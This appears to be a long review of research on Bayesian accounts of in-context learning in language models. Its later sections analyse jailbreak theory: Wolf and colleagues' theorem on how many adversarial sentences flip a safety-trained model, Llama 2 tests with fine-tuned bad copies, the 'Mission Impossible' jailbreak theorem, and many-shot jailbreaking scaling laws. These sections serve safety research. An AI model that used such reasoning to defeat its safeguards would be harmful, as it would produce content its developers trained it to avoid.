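A model can make poor predictions because it starts from a bad prior or because it updates badly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate the two. A standard way to represent a prior about a coin is as α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails. After k heads in n real flips, the predicted chance of heads is

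(α + k) / (α + β + n)

More real flips reduce the error from a bad prior, but they don't reduce the error from bad updating in the same way. For example, a prior of seven imaginary heads and three imaginary tails gives a predicted chance of heads of 36.7% after 15 heads in 50 flips. After 150 heads in 500 flips, the prediction is 30.8%, close to the observed 30%.

Gupta and colleagues used 50 differently worded prompts and found that every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any coin flips. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate. Larger models in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did not learn the bias better than smaller ones.

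To test how the models update, Gupta and colleagues showed each one 100 flips of a coin that came up heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. Ordinary updating weighs all flips equally, so its estimate ends near 50%. The models' estimates ended much closer to 25%. The researchers fitted this behaviour by multiplying the counts of heads and tails by a discount factor, γ, before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 gives ordinary updating. With a smaller γ, the total count can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).

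| Model | Base: γ (largest total count) | Instruction-tuned: γ (largest total count) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 flips) | not reported |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | not reported |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating and attribute most of the models' errors to their priors. The paper's own fits make that hard to accept, because a model that in effect relies on the last two or three flips is not updating correctly on a fixed coin. The coin did change once in 100 flips, and a Bayesian who thought it might change would give recent flips more weight, but such a rare change would not justify discarding nearly everything before the last two.

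A discounting model can also pass some of the martingale checks. For example, a count of three heads and one tail gives heads a 75% chance. If γ is 0.5, another head changes the counts to 2.5 and 0.5 and raises the chance to 83.3%, while a tail changes them to 1.5 and 1.5 and lowers it to 50%. The weighted average is still 75%, as the martingale property requires, even though the order of the flips now matters. The model would therefore pass the drift and pair checks, but it would fail the spread check because its uncertainty stops shrinking. This pattern fits Llama-2-7B's results on short coin sequences, although Falck and colleagues did not fit a discount.

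### Abrupt changes of hypothesis

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues proposed in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) that language models predict from the most probable hypothesis alone, instead of averaging over hypotheses as the mixture formula does. They gave GPT-3.5 sequences of heads and tails that repeated a short pattern, and asked whether a random process had produced them. For each of nine patterns, GPT-3.5 was at first highly confident that the sequence was random, then after some number of flips rapidly became confident that it was not.

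When the researchers asked for more flips, a later version of GPT-3.5 switched just as sharply from random-looking output to the pattern. It gave nearly all of its probability to the three six-flip continuations, out of 64 possible, that fit the pattern. An earlier version's curves for longer patterns were smoother and did not reach certainty.

Averaging can produce an abrupt change, although Bigelow and colleagues argued that the change would have been gradual. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of one half, while a fixed pattern gives the correct flip a probability of 1, so each flip that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's odds. If its prior odds are about one in a million, its weight is 3% after 15 flips, 50% after 20 and 97% after 25. An S-shaped curve therefore fits both accounts. The log-odds would distinguish the accounts better, because under averaging they should rise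 by the same amount with each flip.

GPT-3.5's attempts to imitate a biased coin give clearer evidence. Bigelow and colleagues collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each of 13 biases. GPT-3.5 avoided long runs, as people do when they try to write random sequences, and the share of tails varied less between sequences than it would with a real coin. No mixture of coins can produce this pattern, because uncertainty about the bias makes the share of tails vary more. A rule that corrects for the balance of the last five flips matched the output better, though not completely.

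The Bayesian account could still hold if the hidden source was a person imitating a coin. This may be the case, since the internet contains many such sequences. But this explanation changes the set of hypotheses after the result is known, so the new set would need its own test.

### The cost of depending on order

Since exact Bayesian inference fails, the size of the error becomes the more useful question. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured it with the same logarithmic penalty that pre-training uses, expressed in bits (logarithms to base 2). The cost is the extra penalty that a language model pays, on average, compared with a Bayesian. For data whose order carries no information, they proved that this cost splits into two parts:

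average cost of one ordering = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of relying on a single ordering

The averaged prediction is the mean of the model's predictions over many orderings of the same examples. The last term is never negative, and it is zero if the order makes no difference. A model could be Bayesian "in expectation" in the sense that its averaged prediction may be nearly right even though each individual prediction depends on an arbitrary order.

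After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per toss higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and Qwen2.5-14B's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible outcomes, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues had mixed 1% uniform guessing into the models' predictions to prevent extreme losses. These differences are small compared with the one bit per toss that even the best predictor loses on a fair coin, but they don't rule out heavy discounting of earlier tosses. By a rough calculation, a predictor that used only the last 30 of the 256 tosses would also lose about 0.02 bits per toss more than the Bayesian predictor.

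With many examples, nearly every sensible method gives similar predictions, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies. After four examples with four possible outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B's prediction, averaged over orderings of the examples, was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency-based one. After 256 examples the difference was 0.001 bits. The early gap arose mainly because the frequency rule gives zero probability to outcomes that have not yet appeared, whereas the models give them some. Adding one to each count fixes this, and the models were then about equally close to the Bayesian prediction and the adjusted rule. But the adjusted rule is itself the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior, so this comparison did not test a non-Bayesian account.

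The dependence on order comes largely from positional encoding, which tells a transformer where each token is in the text. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of 21. The predictions also became slightly worse, so positional encoding was not simply a removable fault in an otherwise Bayesian model. In small transformers trained from scratch without positional encoding, the variation almost vanished. The researchers had designed these networks so that their output ignored order unless positions were supplied, so this result mainly confirmed that the design worked.

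Order sensitivity increases the loss slightly on some tasks and more on others. Averaging over orderings reduced the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.002 from about 0.72. When the prompts contained pieces of evidence for answering factual questions, averaging reduced the loss by about 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

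### Networks with a known training prior

Experimenters who train small networks from scratch choose the training tasks, so they can calculate what a perfect Bayesian would have learned from them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues did this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, w. Each example had eight random inputs, x, and an output, y, equal to their weighted sum plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it.

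The researchers drew M tasks from a bell-shaped distribution and used only those for training. A Bayesian who knew the M tasks would estimate the weights as

w = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far. This is the mixture of authors again, with a training task in place of each author. A Bayesian who knew only the bell-shaped distribution would use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for tasks outside the training set:

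w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

In this formula, X holds the inputs seen so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior was the set of training tasks, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. More data per task brought the transformer closer to the Bayesian predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, although this meant a higher training loss than it could have achieved.

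The network did better on new tasks than a Bayesian whose prior was an optimally blurred version of the training tasks, so blurring the memorised tasks does not explain the change. The threshold also rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the number of regression weights went from 8 to 32, far more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible ones. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. The derivation by Xie and colleagues assumes such inference, so the result shows where their account stops working, at least for regression.

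Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, brought the result back into a Bayesian framework by applying Bayes' rule to training as well. They treated the network's prediction as a weighted average of two predictors: a memorising one that knows the training tasks, and a generalising one that knows the distribution they came from. After N training steps, the log-odds of memorising are

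log-odds = c·N^(1−α)·(L_G − L_M) − log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are their complexities, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. The first term grows with training and favours memorising, because the memorising predictor fits the training tasks better. The second term penalises the memorising predictor because it has to store every task. A network trained on a moderate number of tasks should therefore generalise first and memorise later, as earlier experiments had found. With very many tasks, the penalty is large and the advantage in loss is small, so the switch to memorising comes much later.

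The formula's only free parameters are c, α and β. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to part of the results from 11 training runs in each of three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. The formula also predicted the networks' outputs under conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 combinations of setting and network, it explained on average 97% of the variance in regression, matched 92% of classifications and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs for urns.

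The formula also implies a time at which a network switches from generalising to memorising:

N* = [log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β) / (c·(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time. In the urn experiments, the time rose faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as the model predicted, although the last two switches departed from the predicted curve. This result is some evidence of the model's predictive power, since the researchers had not fitted it to the switching times. The task threshold and the temporary generalisation are weaker evidence, because they were already known when the researchers built the model.

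The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for four times as long and found its threshold unchanged, which suggested a lasting difference in how the networks learn. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, networks kept moving slowly towards memorising, so the threshold might only reflect how long researchers are willing to train. But their formula also allows the switching time to become infinite when the two predictors' losses are nearly equal, which would make the two accounts hard to tell apart.

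### What "approximately Bayesian" can still mean

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that researchers should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. Without stated assumptions, any rule for predicting the next observation counts as Bayesian, because the rule implies a probability for every possible sequence, and a Bayesian whose only hypothesis was that distribution would make the same predictions. For example, ridge regression is Bayesian if the prior covers all tasks, but not if it contains only the training tasks.

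A test could show the claim that models are approximately Bayesian on average to be false if researchers fix the hypotheses, the prior and the acceptable error in advance, and use few enough examples that rival methods make different predictions. Chlon and colleagues met part of this standard, because they used a textbook prior and their models could have matched the raw frequencies more closely than the Bayesian predictions. The claim held for coins and simple categories, but researchers have not yet tested it against an equally simple rival with a short memory. The discounts found by Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a rival would be a serious competitor.

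This weaker claim is enough for some uses of the two-author mixture. It supports predictions, averaged over many prompts and orderings, of whether more examples of a behaviour will make it more likely, or roughly how many examples a typical prompt needs. It does not justify a forecast for one particular prompt, or filling in missing patients in a drug trial, where the result depends on the model's uncertainty and on long generated sequences.

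Forecasts about very rare behaviours are also unreliable, because they assume that evidence keeps adding up. In the earlier two-author example, it took nine sentences to overcome a prior of 0.01%. If older sentences lost weight at the rate fitted to Llama-3.1-8B while the prior kept its full weight, it would take six sentences instead of five to overcome a prior of 1%, and no number of sentences would overcome a prior of 0.01%.

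## The theorem that a prompt can bring out any behaviour left in the mixture

In the two-author mixture, enough bad text will make the bad author the more probable one, however small its prior, as long as that prior is above zero. Wolf and colleagues made this idea a theorem in April 2023, using a framework they called Behavior Expectation Bounds. The theorem gives a prompt length sufficient to make a well-behaved model behave badly. The main text of the 2023 paper reported no experiments, but the 2024 version added tests on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta.

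### How long the prompt has to be

The framework scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one behaviour at a time. For example, a sentence that politely advises a smoker to stop trying to quit scores well on politeness and badly on helpfulness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the expected score of the next sentence it writes.

The model is again the two-author mixture, with a prior weight of a on the bad component. The theorem needs two more numbers:

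- β, the distinguishability, is a lower limit on the evidence per sentence. When the bad component is writing, each new sentence must raise its log-odds by more than β on average.
- γ, the badness, is a negative number. The bad component's expected score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor for coin flips.)

In the earlier example, each bad sentence was three times as likely under the bad author, which provides log 3, or about 1.1, units of evidence. A β of 10 corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000.

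Under these conditions, for any margin ε above zero, some prompt of

n = (1/β) · (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. Suppose that log 1/a is 30, so that the bad component has a prior of about one in ten trillion, and that β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The formula then gives (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 3.4 sentences. Making the bad component another thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence, whereas halving β would double the length.

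The proof considers prompts of n sentences sampled from the bad component. Each sentence adds more than β on average to the log-odds of the bad component against the good one, so a whole prompt adds more than nβ on average, and at least one prompt must add more than nβ. The good component is less than e^(−nβ) times as likely as the bad one to generate that prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the good component after the prompt are then below e^(−nβ)/a. Because scores lie between −1 and +1, the good component can shift the expected score by at most twice those odds. Setting e^(−nβ) equal to aε/4 keeps the shift below ε, and solving for n gives the formula.

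This argument shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. Wolf and colleagues also proved that most prompts sampled from the bad component work if they are long enough. The proof assumes that the variance of the evidence per sentence is at most σ². For a success rate of at least 1 − δ, the prompt must have more than 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences and must also be about twice as long as the first formula requires. With the values they estimated from Llama models, 4σ²/(β²δ) is about 5 to 40 sentences for a 90% success rate.

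### Protective prompts, conversations and best-of-n

Developers often put a protective prompt, a fixed text that encourages good behaviour, before anything the user writes. In the mixture, this text is evidence for the good component, and the user has to cancel it out. If β′ is an upper limit on the evidence that a good sentence provides, a protective prompt of m sentences adds

(β′/β)·m + (σ/β)·√(m/δ) + 1

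sentences to the length that guarantees bad behaviour with probability 1 − δ. The main term is proportional to m. With β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50, which are values from the Llama experiments, and with δ = 0.1, ten protective sentences add about 20 sentences to the user's prompt.

In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect. A model that is still well behaved will probably refuse a bad request, and the refusal becomes part of the context for its next reply. The user has to offset each of these refusals, so a conversation takes more bad text in total than a single prompt. Once the bad component dominates, the model's replies start to reinforce it. The 2023 version of the paper also proved that a model turned in this way stays misaligned until the later conversation is roughly as long as the prompt that turned it.

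Another safeguard is to have the model write n answers and return the highest-scoring one. A bad answer gets through only if all n come from the bad component. If the good component has a small weight x, the chance that at least one answer comes from it is about nx, so the prompt must make x about n times smaller than it would for a single answer. That takes log n more units of evidence, or (log n)/β more sentences. With β = 10, choosing the best of a thousand answers adds only 0.7 of a sentence to the required prompt.

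Wolf and colleagues also extended the 2023 theorem from two components to many personas. The required prompt length then depends mainly on log(1/w)/β, where w is the persona's prior weight, so a rare but distinctive persona can be easier to bring out than a common one. For example, a persona with log(1/w) = 30 and β = 10 takes about three sentences, while one with log(1/w) = 10 and β = 2 takes about five, even though the second persona is initially e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable.

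### The tests on Llama 2

There is no known way to extract a bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a substitute. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model with 13 billion parameters, on statements that displayed one bad behaviour. The statements came from an existing collection with 500 good and 500 bad examples for each of more than 100 behaviours. The main tests used two of these behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

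To estimate β, the researchers used the unmodified chat model as the good component. They had a bad copy write prompts of various lengths and continue each one for eight tokens, then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the continuation. The average log-ratio stayed above about 20 at every prompt length for agreeableness, and was roughly half as large for immigration.

A second experiment tested whether the chat model would come to write like a bad copy. In a mixture, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from its bad component after n sentences is at most

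log(1 + e^(log 1/a − βn))

This limit starts near log 1/a, falls by about β with each sentence and then levels off at zero. The measured divergence also fell towards zero. A straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave an estimate of log 1/a three times that of β, which implies that the model should switch behaviour at about the third sentence.

The researchers then checked the model's behaviour. They drew 32 answers after each sentence of ten prompts and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each answer was good or bad. The theory limits the share of good answers to

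1 / (1 + e^(βn − log 1/a))

which is an S-shaped curve running downwards, with its midpoint at n = log(1/a)/β. After one sentence, all the answers were still good. The share then fell along a curve of roughly this shape, and the change came at about the predicted length. Llama 2's default protective prompt delayed it by about one sentence. The formula for protective prompts would have allowed a delay of more than three sentences even for a prompt of a single sentence, so it greatly overestimates the protection in this case. That does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a length that is sufficient.

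The match at three sentences modestly supports the theorem. Wolf and colleagues estimated the changeover from probabilities and then found it in the model's answers, without fitting the curve to those answers. But the two measurements are closely related, because once the divergence is near zero, the chat model writes almost exactly like the bad copy and its answers have to be about as bad, whether or not Bayes' rule caused the convergence. The steepness of the curve would be a better test. With log 1/a = 30 and β = 10, the limit on good answers is 99.995% after two sentences, 50% after three and 0.005% after four. An average over ten prompts that turn the model at slightly different points would look much smoother, and Wolf and colleagues did not compare their curve with any rival curve.

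The choice of bad copy is a more serious problem. The experiments used two bad copies, trained on the same kind of statements in different formats. Wolf and colleagues estimated β with one copy, whose format they chose because the chat model resisted text from it. They tested convergence with the other copy, which the chat model came to imitate.

The mixture formula implies that the copy the model resisted was not one of its components, at least not with a prior anywhere near the estimates. If the bad component has prior a, the whole model gives any text at least a times the probability that the component gives it. The text's log-probability under the component can therefore exceed its log-probability under the whole model by at most log 1/a, however long the text is. Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/a at between 18 and 30. At 20 units per sentence, the copy that the model resisted exceeds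 this limit within two sentences. The same opinions brought out bad behaviour in one format and not in another, and the theory gave no way to tell in advance which format would work.

### Rarer but easier to single out

In the 2023 paper, Wolf and colleagues conjectured that safety training lowers α but raises β, which they had not yet tested. Such training makes good sentences more probable and bad ones less probable, which should also make the model better at telling them apart. A mildly rude sentence that could once have come from either component would then be strong evidence for the bad one.

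If the conjecture is right, training can make a model much safer in ordinary use without making the prompt needed to bring out bad behaviour any longer. Suppose a base model has log 1/a = 5 and β = 1.5, and training changes these to 30 and 10. The bad component becomes about 70 billion times rarer, but the changeover moves from 3.3 sentences to 3. The required prompt gets shorter whenever β grows by a larger factor than log 1/a. Wolf and colleagues suggested that this might explain why Perez and colleagues had found that some undesired behaviours became more common with more reinforcement learning from human feedback.

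The 2024 version compared the chat model with the Llama 2 13B base model. Wolf and colleagues estimated the base model's β from how quickly its divergence from a bad copy fell. They got a value between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value for both behaviours. The base model also started to give bad answers after a single sentence and changed more smoothly than the chat model.

The conjecture deserves some credit as a prediction, since it appeared more than a year before the comparison and the result could have gone the other way. But the comparison was weak. The bad copies for the two models used different text formats, and format had already proved important in the chat model. The base model's answers were also mostly bad or irrelevant, so the researchers counted bad answers for that model and good answers for the chat model. With one pair of models and two behaviours, it is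 hard to say how much of the fivefold difference came from safety training. Wolf and colleagues left the conjecture open, and the curves that other researchers later measured on much longer prompts are a better test of it.

### Which assumptions do the work

Since the two-part split alone rules nothing out, the theorem depends on the requirements that the bad component stays bad and stays distinguishable.

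If a model ignores its prompt and independently makes each sentence bad with a probability of 1%, no prompt can make bad behaviour more likely, even though its probability is above zero. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a model has no component that is always bad. The model writes ten bad sentences in a row with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so an always-bad component could have a prior of at most 10⁻²⁰. This limit approaches zero for longer runs of bad sentences, so the prior must be zero.

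The abstract of the 2023 paper claimed the result for any behaviour with a "finite probability" of appearing, but the proof needs a finite probability that the model is writing as an author who stays bad whatever comes next. This condition excludes an author who is sometimes bad and sometimes good, and it fits poorly with the claim that characters in a text can flip into their opposites. The 2024 abstract added that the result holds "within the limits of this framework".

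The 2023 paper also stated informally that some prompt would produce the behaviour with probability 1, but the formal theorem guarantees only that the average score will be close to γ or lower. If the bad component scores −1 on 60% of its sentences and +1 on the rest, its average is −0.2, and the theorem can guarantee bad sentences only about 60% of the time.

The requirement on β means that the good component must keep assigning low probability to the bad text, however much of it the prompt already contains. If the good component adapted to the conversation, each further bad sentence would become less improbable under it and so provide less evidence against it. Wolf and colleagues showed that a version of the theorem still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly, as a power of the prompt's length. If it shrinks as one over the square root of the length, the prompt in the earlier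 example needs about 11 sentences instead of 3.4.

The theorem fails if the total evidence has an upper limit, as it would under the discounts that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips. At the rate for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sentences worth 10 units each could never add up to more than about 19, too little to overcome a log 1/a of 30. It is unclear whether models discount bad sentences in the same way. Llama 2 switched to bad behaviour after about three sentences, but the experiment did not measure the prior independently of this switch.

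To support the mixture assumption, Wolf and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal states of Llama models. It distinguished good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This is good evidence that the models represent the difference, but a model could represent it without treating a text as the work of one of two fixed authors. To the objection that nobody has access to the bad component, Wolf and colleagues replied that text from a fine-tuned substitute worked in practice.

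The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights and no outside checks other than choosing the best of n answers, where the system always delivers one of them. It doesn't cover a separate filter that can block every answer, or activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it runs. Wolf and colleagues proposed activation steering as a possible remedy in their 2024 conference slides.

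The 2023 paper suggested limiting the length of conversations as another safeguard, but the theorem gives little support for this. It shows that some prompt of a certain length can bring out the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a shorter prompt doing the same. If the estimate of about three sentences is right, a limit strict enough to help would also make the model almost useless.

### Jailbreaks and the word "impossibility"

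By April 2023, users were already getting ChatGPT to ignore its safety training by asking it to play a malicious character, and Wolf and colleagues cited these cases as large-scale demonstrations of their theorem. They also cited work from 2019 in which short adversarial prompts triggered bad behaviour in language models. Because such prompts were already known, their existence doesn't count as a successful prediction of the theory. The theorem's contribution was to relate the required prompt length to the prior and the evidence per sentence, but Wolf and colleagues had little data to test the exact form of that relationship.

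An upper limit on prompt length is also difficult to refute. Even if a thousand prompts of the stated length fail, an untried one may still work. The result about typical prompts is easier to refute, because researchers can sample such prompts and count the failures, although they still need a good substitute for the bad component.

The construction uses text that a bad author would plausibly write, but some known attacks add strings of characters that look meaningless to a person. The mixture can account for these attacks if the strings have a high likelihood under the bad component, but nothing in the model implies that they do.

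A second theorem reached a similar conclusion without a mixture of authors. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split a request into a concept, such as the harmful topic, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. Their main assumptions are that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, and that rewording can move the model's distribution over answers by up to a distance ε. They then proved that an attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

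1 − c · (1 − Φ(z + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z grows with the number of harmful answers. The factor c measures how tightly training has concentrated the model on answers so safe that the attacker cannot reach a harmful one.

With 10,001 possible answers and ε = 0.05, the last term is 5, which raises Φ from 2% to 99.9%. If c is 1, the attacker then almost always succeeds. But if c is above about 740, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Safety training aims to produce this kind of concentration, so the theorem is informative only if the training has largely failed to do so. As in the work of Wolf and colleagues, the conclusion depends on how much influence the attacker is assumed to have over the model.

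Su and colleagues do give a reason why bad behaviour might remain possible after training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The best solution under this penalty multiplies each answer's earlier probability by an exponential function of its reward, so any answer that was possible before training stays possible. If a bad answer gets 3 units less reward than a good one and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training divides the bad answer's odds by e³⁰, making it as rare as the bad component in the worked example. This supports the premise that training makes bad answers rare without removing them, but it does not show that those answers come from a component that stays bad.

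The wording of these results was often broader than the proofs, which showed that under particular assumptions, making a behaviour rare is not enough to stop a prompt from bringing it out. In 2023, Wolf and colleagues headed their main theorem "Alignment impossibility" and wrote that an adversarial prompt could reverse any realistic alignment process. They limited the claim to "frozen" models in the 2024 version, but the slides for the same paper again included the claim that a long enough prompt can always misalign such a model, without the theorem's other conditions. Su and colleagues named their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable". A reader who saw only these phrases could easily conclude that safe language models had been proved impossible.

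Researchers mostly used the results to argue for other kinds of safeguard. Glukhov (2024), in *Position*, argued that the limits of censoring language models are a reason to look for methods with security guarantees. The index ML Anthology lists a 2025 workshop paper by Wolf and several of the same co-authors on how steering methods reduce a model's helpfulness.

Su and colleagues changed the training penalty so that, for harmful requests, it compared the new model with the earlier model's answers to the same request preceded by a safety reminder. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, the average success rate across eleven types of test, including plain requests, fell from 42% with the standard method to 37%. On a second collection, AdvBench, it fell from 28% to 21%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

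## Forecasting how many examples revive a trained-away behaviour

The theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to bring back a rare behaviour, but not how quickly the behaviour becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer. Researchers could measure this once models accepted much longer prompts. At the start of 2023 a prompt could hold about 4,000 tokens, and by 2024 some models took a million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's tendency to continue an unwanted behaviour rose along a power law as the prompt included more examples of it, up to hundreds. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that in-context learning of harmless tasks follows the same kind of curve, and that training a model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed" the effect.

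The power law describes −log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted reply after n examples:

−log p = C·n^(−α)

This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. C sets its height and α sets its slope. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes earlier results in which safety training raised the line but did not change its slope.

Suppose C is 4 and α is 0.5. The unwanted reply then has a probability of 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256. If training doubles C, the probability after one example drops to 0.03%, and it takes 64 examples to reach 37%. Reaching any given probability now takes four times as many examples. In the two-author mixture, cutting the prior adds a fixed number of examples instead of multiplying the number needed.

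### A law derived from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, which they revised in 2025, worked out what curve an ideal Bayesian would produce. Suppose the prompt contains n examples of one kind, and the hidden source is one of several tasks. Task m has a prior ρₘ and gives each example a probability Pₘ. If the examples are independent once the task is known, all n together have a probability of Pₘⁿ under task m. Bayes' rule makes the weight on each task proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ, and the weighted average of the tasks' predictions for the next example is

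p(next example) = Σ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘPₘⁿ

The derivation treats all the examples as identical, which is why a single power can replace a product of different probabilities. Real examples are several tokens long, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiplied n by a fitted coefficient K, the efficiency of in-context learning. With one task that matches the examples (+) and the rest grouped together (−), the law becomes

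p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

P⁺ is the probability of an example under its own task, and P⁻ its probability under the others. If K is 0.1, ten examples count as much as one full observation would. The log-odds of the matching task are log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻), which is the straight line of the two-author mixture with K added. The matching task becomes the more probable one at

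n = log(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) / (K·log(P⁺/P⁻))

For example, let P⁺ be 0.9 and P⁻ be 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 9, and let K be 0.1. The behaviour then takes over after about 31 examples if its prior is one in a thousand, and after about 63 if its prior is one in a million.

| Examples | Weight, prior 1 in 1,000 | Next-example probability | Weight, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Next-example probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
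| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 16% | 0.008% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 79% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 90% | 35% | 38% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 90% | 98% | 88% |

With the lower prior, a developer who tested the model with up to 40 examples would see almost no change and could wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that every example adds the same amount of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models the evidence from n examples as growing more slowly, in proportion to n^(1−α). If α were 0.5 and the first crossing still came at 31 examples, the thousandfold cut in the prior would move it to about 126 instead of 63.

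The parameters can also be hard to tell apart. A prior of one in a million with a K of 0.2 gives a crossing at 31 examples, and so does a prior of one in a thousand with a K of 0.1. The two curves differ only in steepness, and averaging over many prompts blurs that difference.

### Small models with known sources

Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small transformers trained on GINC, a synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues, with five equally likely sources. They compared it with a power law, a "bounded" power law that also levels off when there are few examples, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability.

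The formulas had nearly equal errors when fitted to the whole curve, from 0.027 for the logistic curve to 0.028 for the Bayesian law. Predicting the rest of each curve from its first 5% is a harder test. The Bayesian law did best on it, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

The advantage disappeared when the formulas had more data. These are the average errors over models of five depths, from 3 to 16 layers:

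| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law's good forecast at 5% also depended on a modelling choice, not on Bayes' rule alone. To limit the number of parameters, Arora and colleagues forced some of the probabilities to be equal. A different restriction of this kind raised the law's error to 0.060, almost as high as the power law's. With no restriction the error was 0.182, the worst of all, although this version fitted the complete curves about as well as the logistic curve did.

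The law's parameters provide better evidence for it, because the researchers knew the true prior on GINC. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as the true ones were. K generally rose with the length of the examples, as Xie and colleagues' theory implies. A power law has no parameters that can be checked this way.

### Seven real models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used six datasets, which covered factual statements, logical reasoning, three personality tests (for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and harmful requests. They built 50 long prompts for each model and dataset, and left out the last tenth of each model's context window, where many models got worse.

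The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law differed significantly only from the logistic curve.

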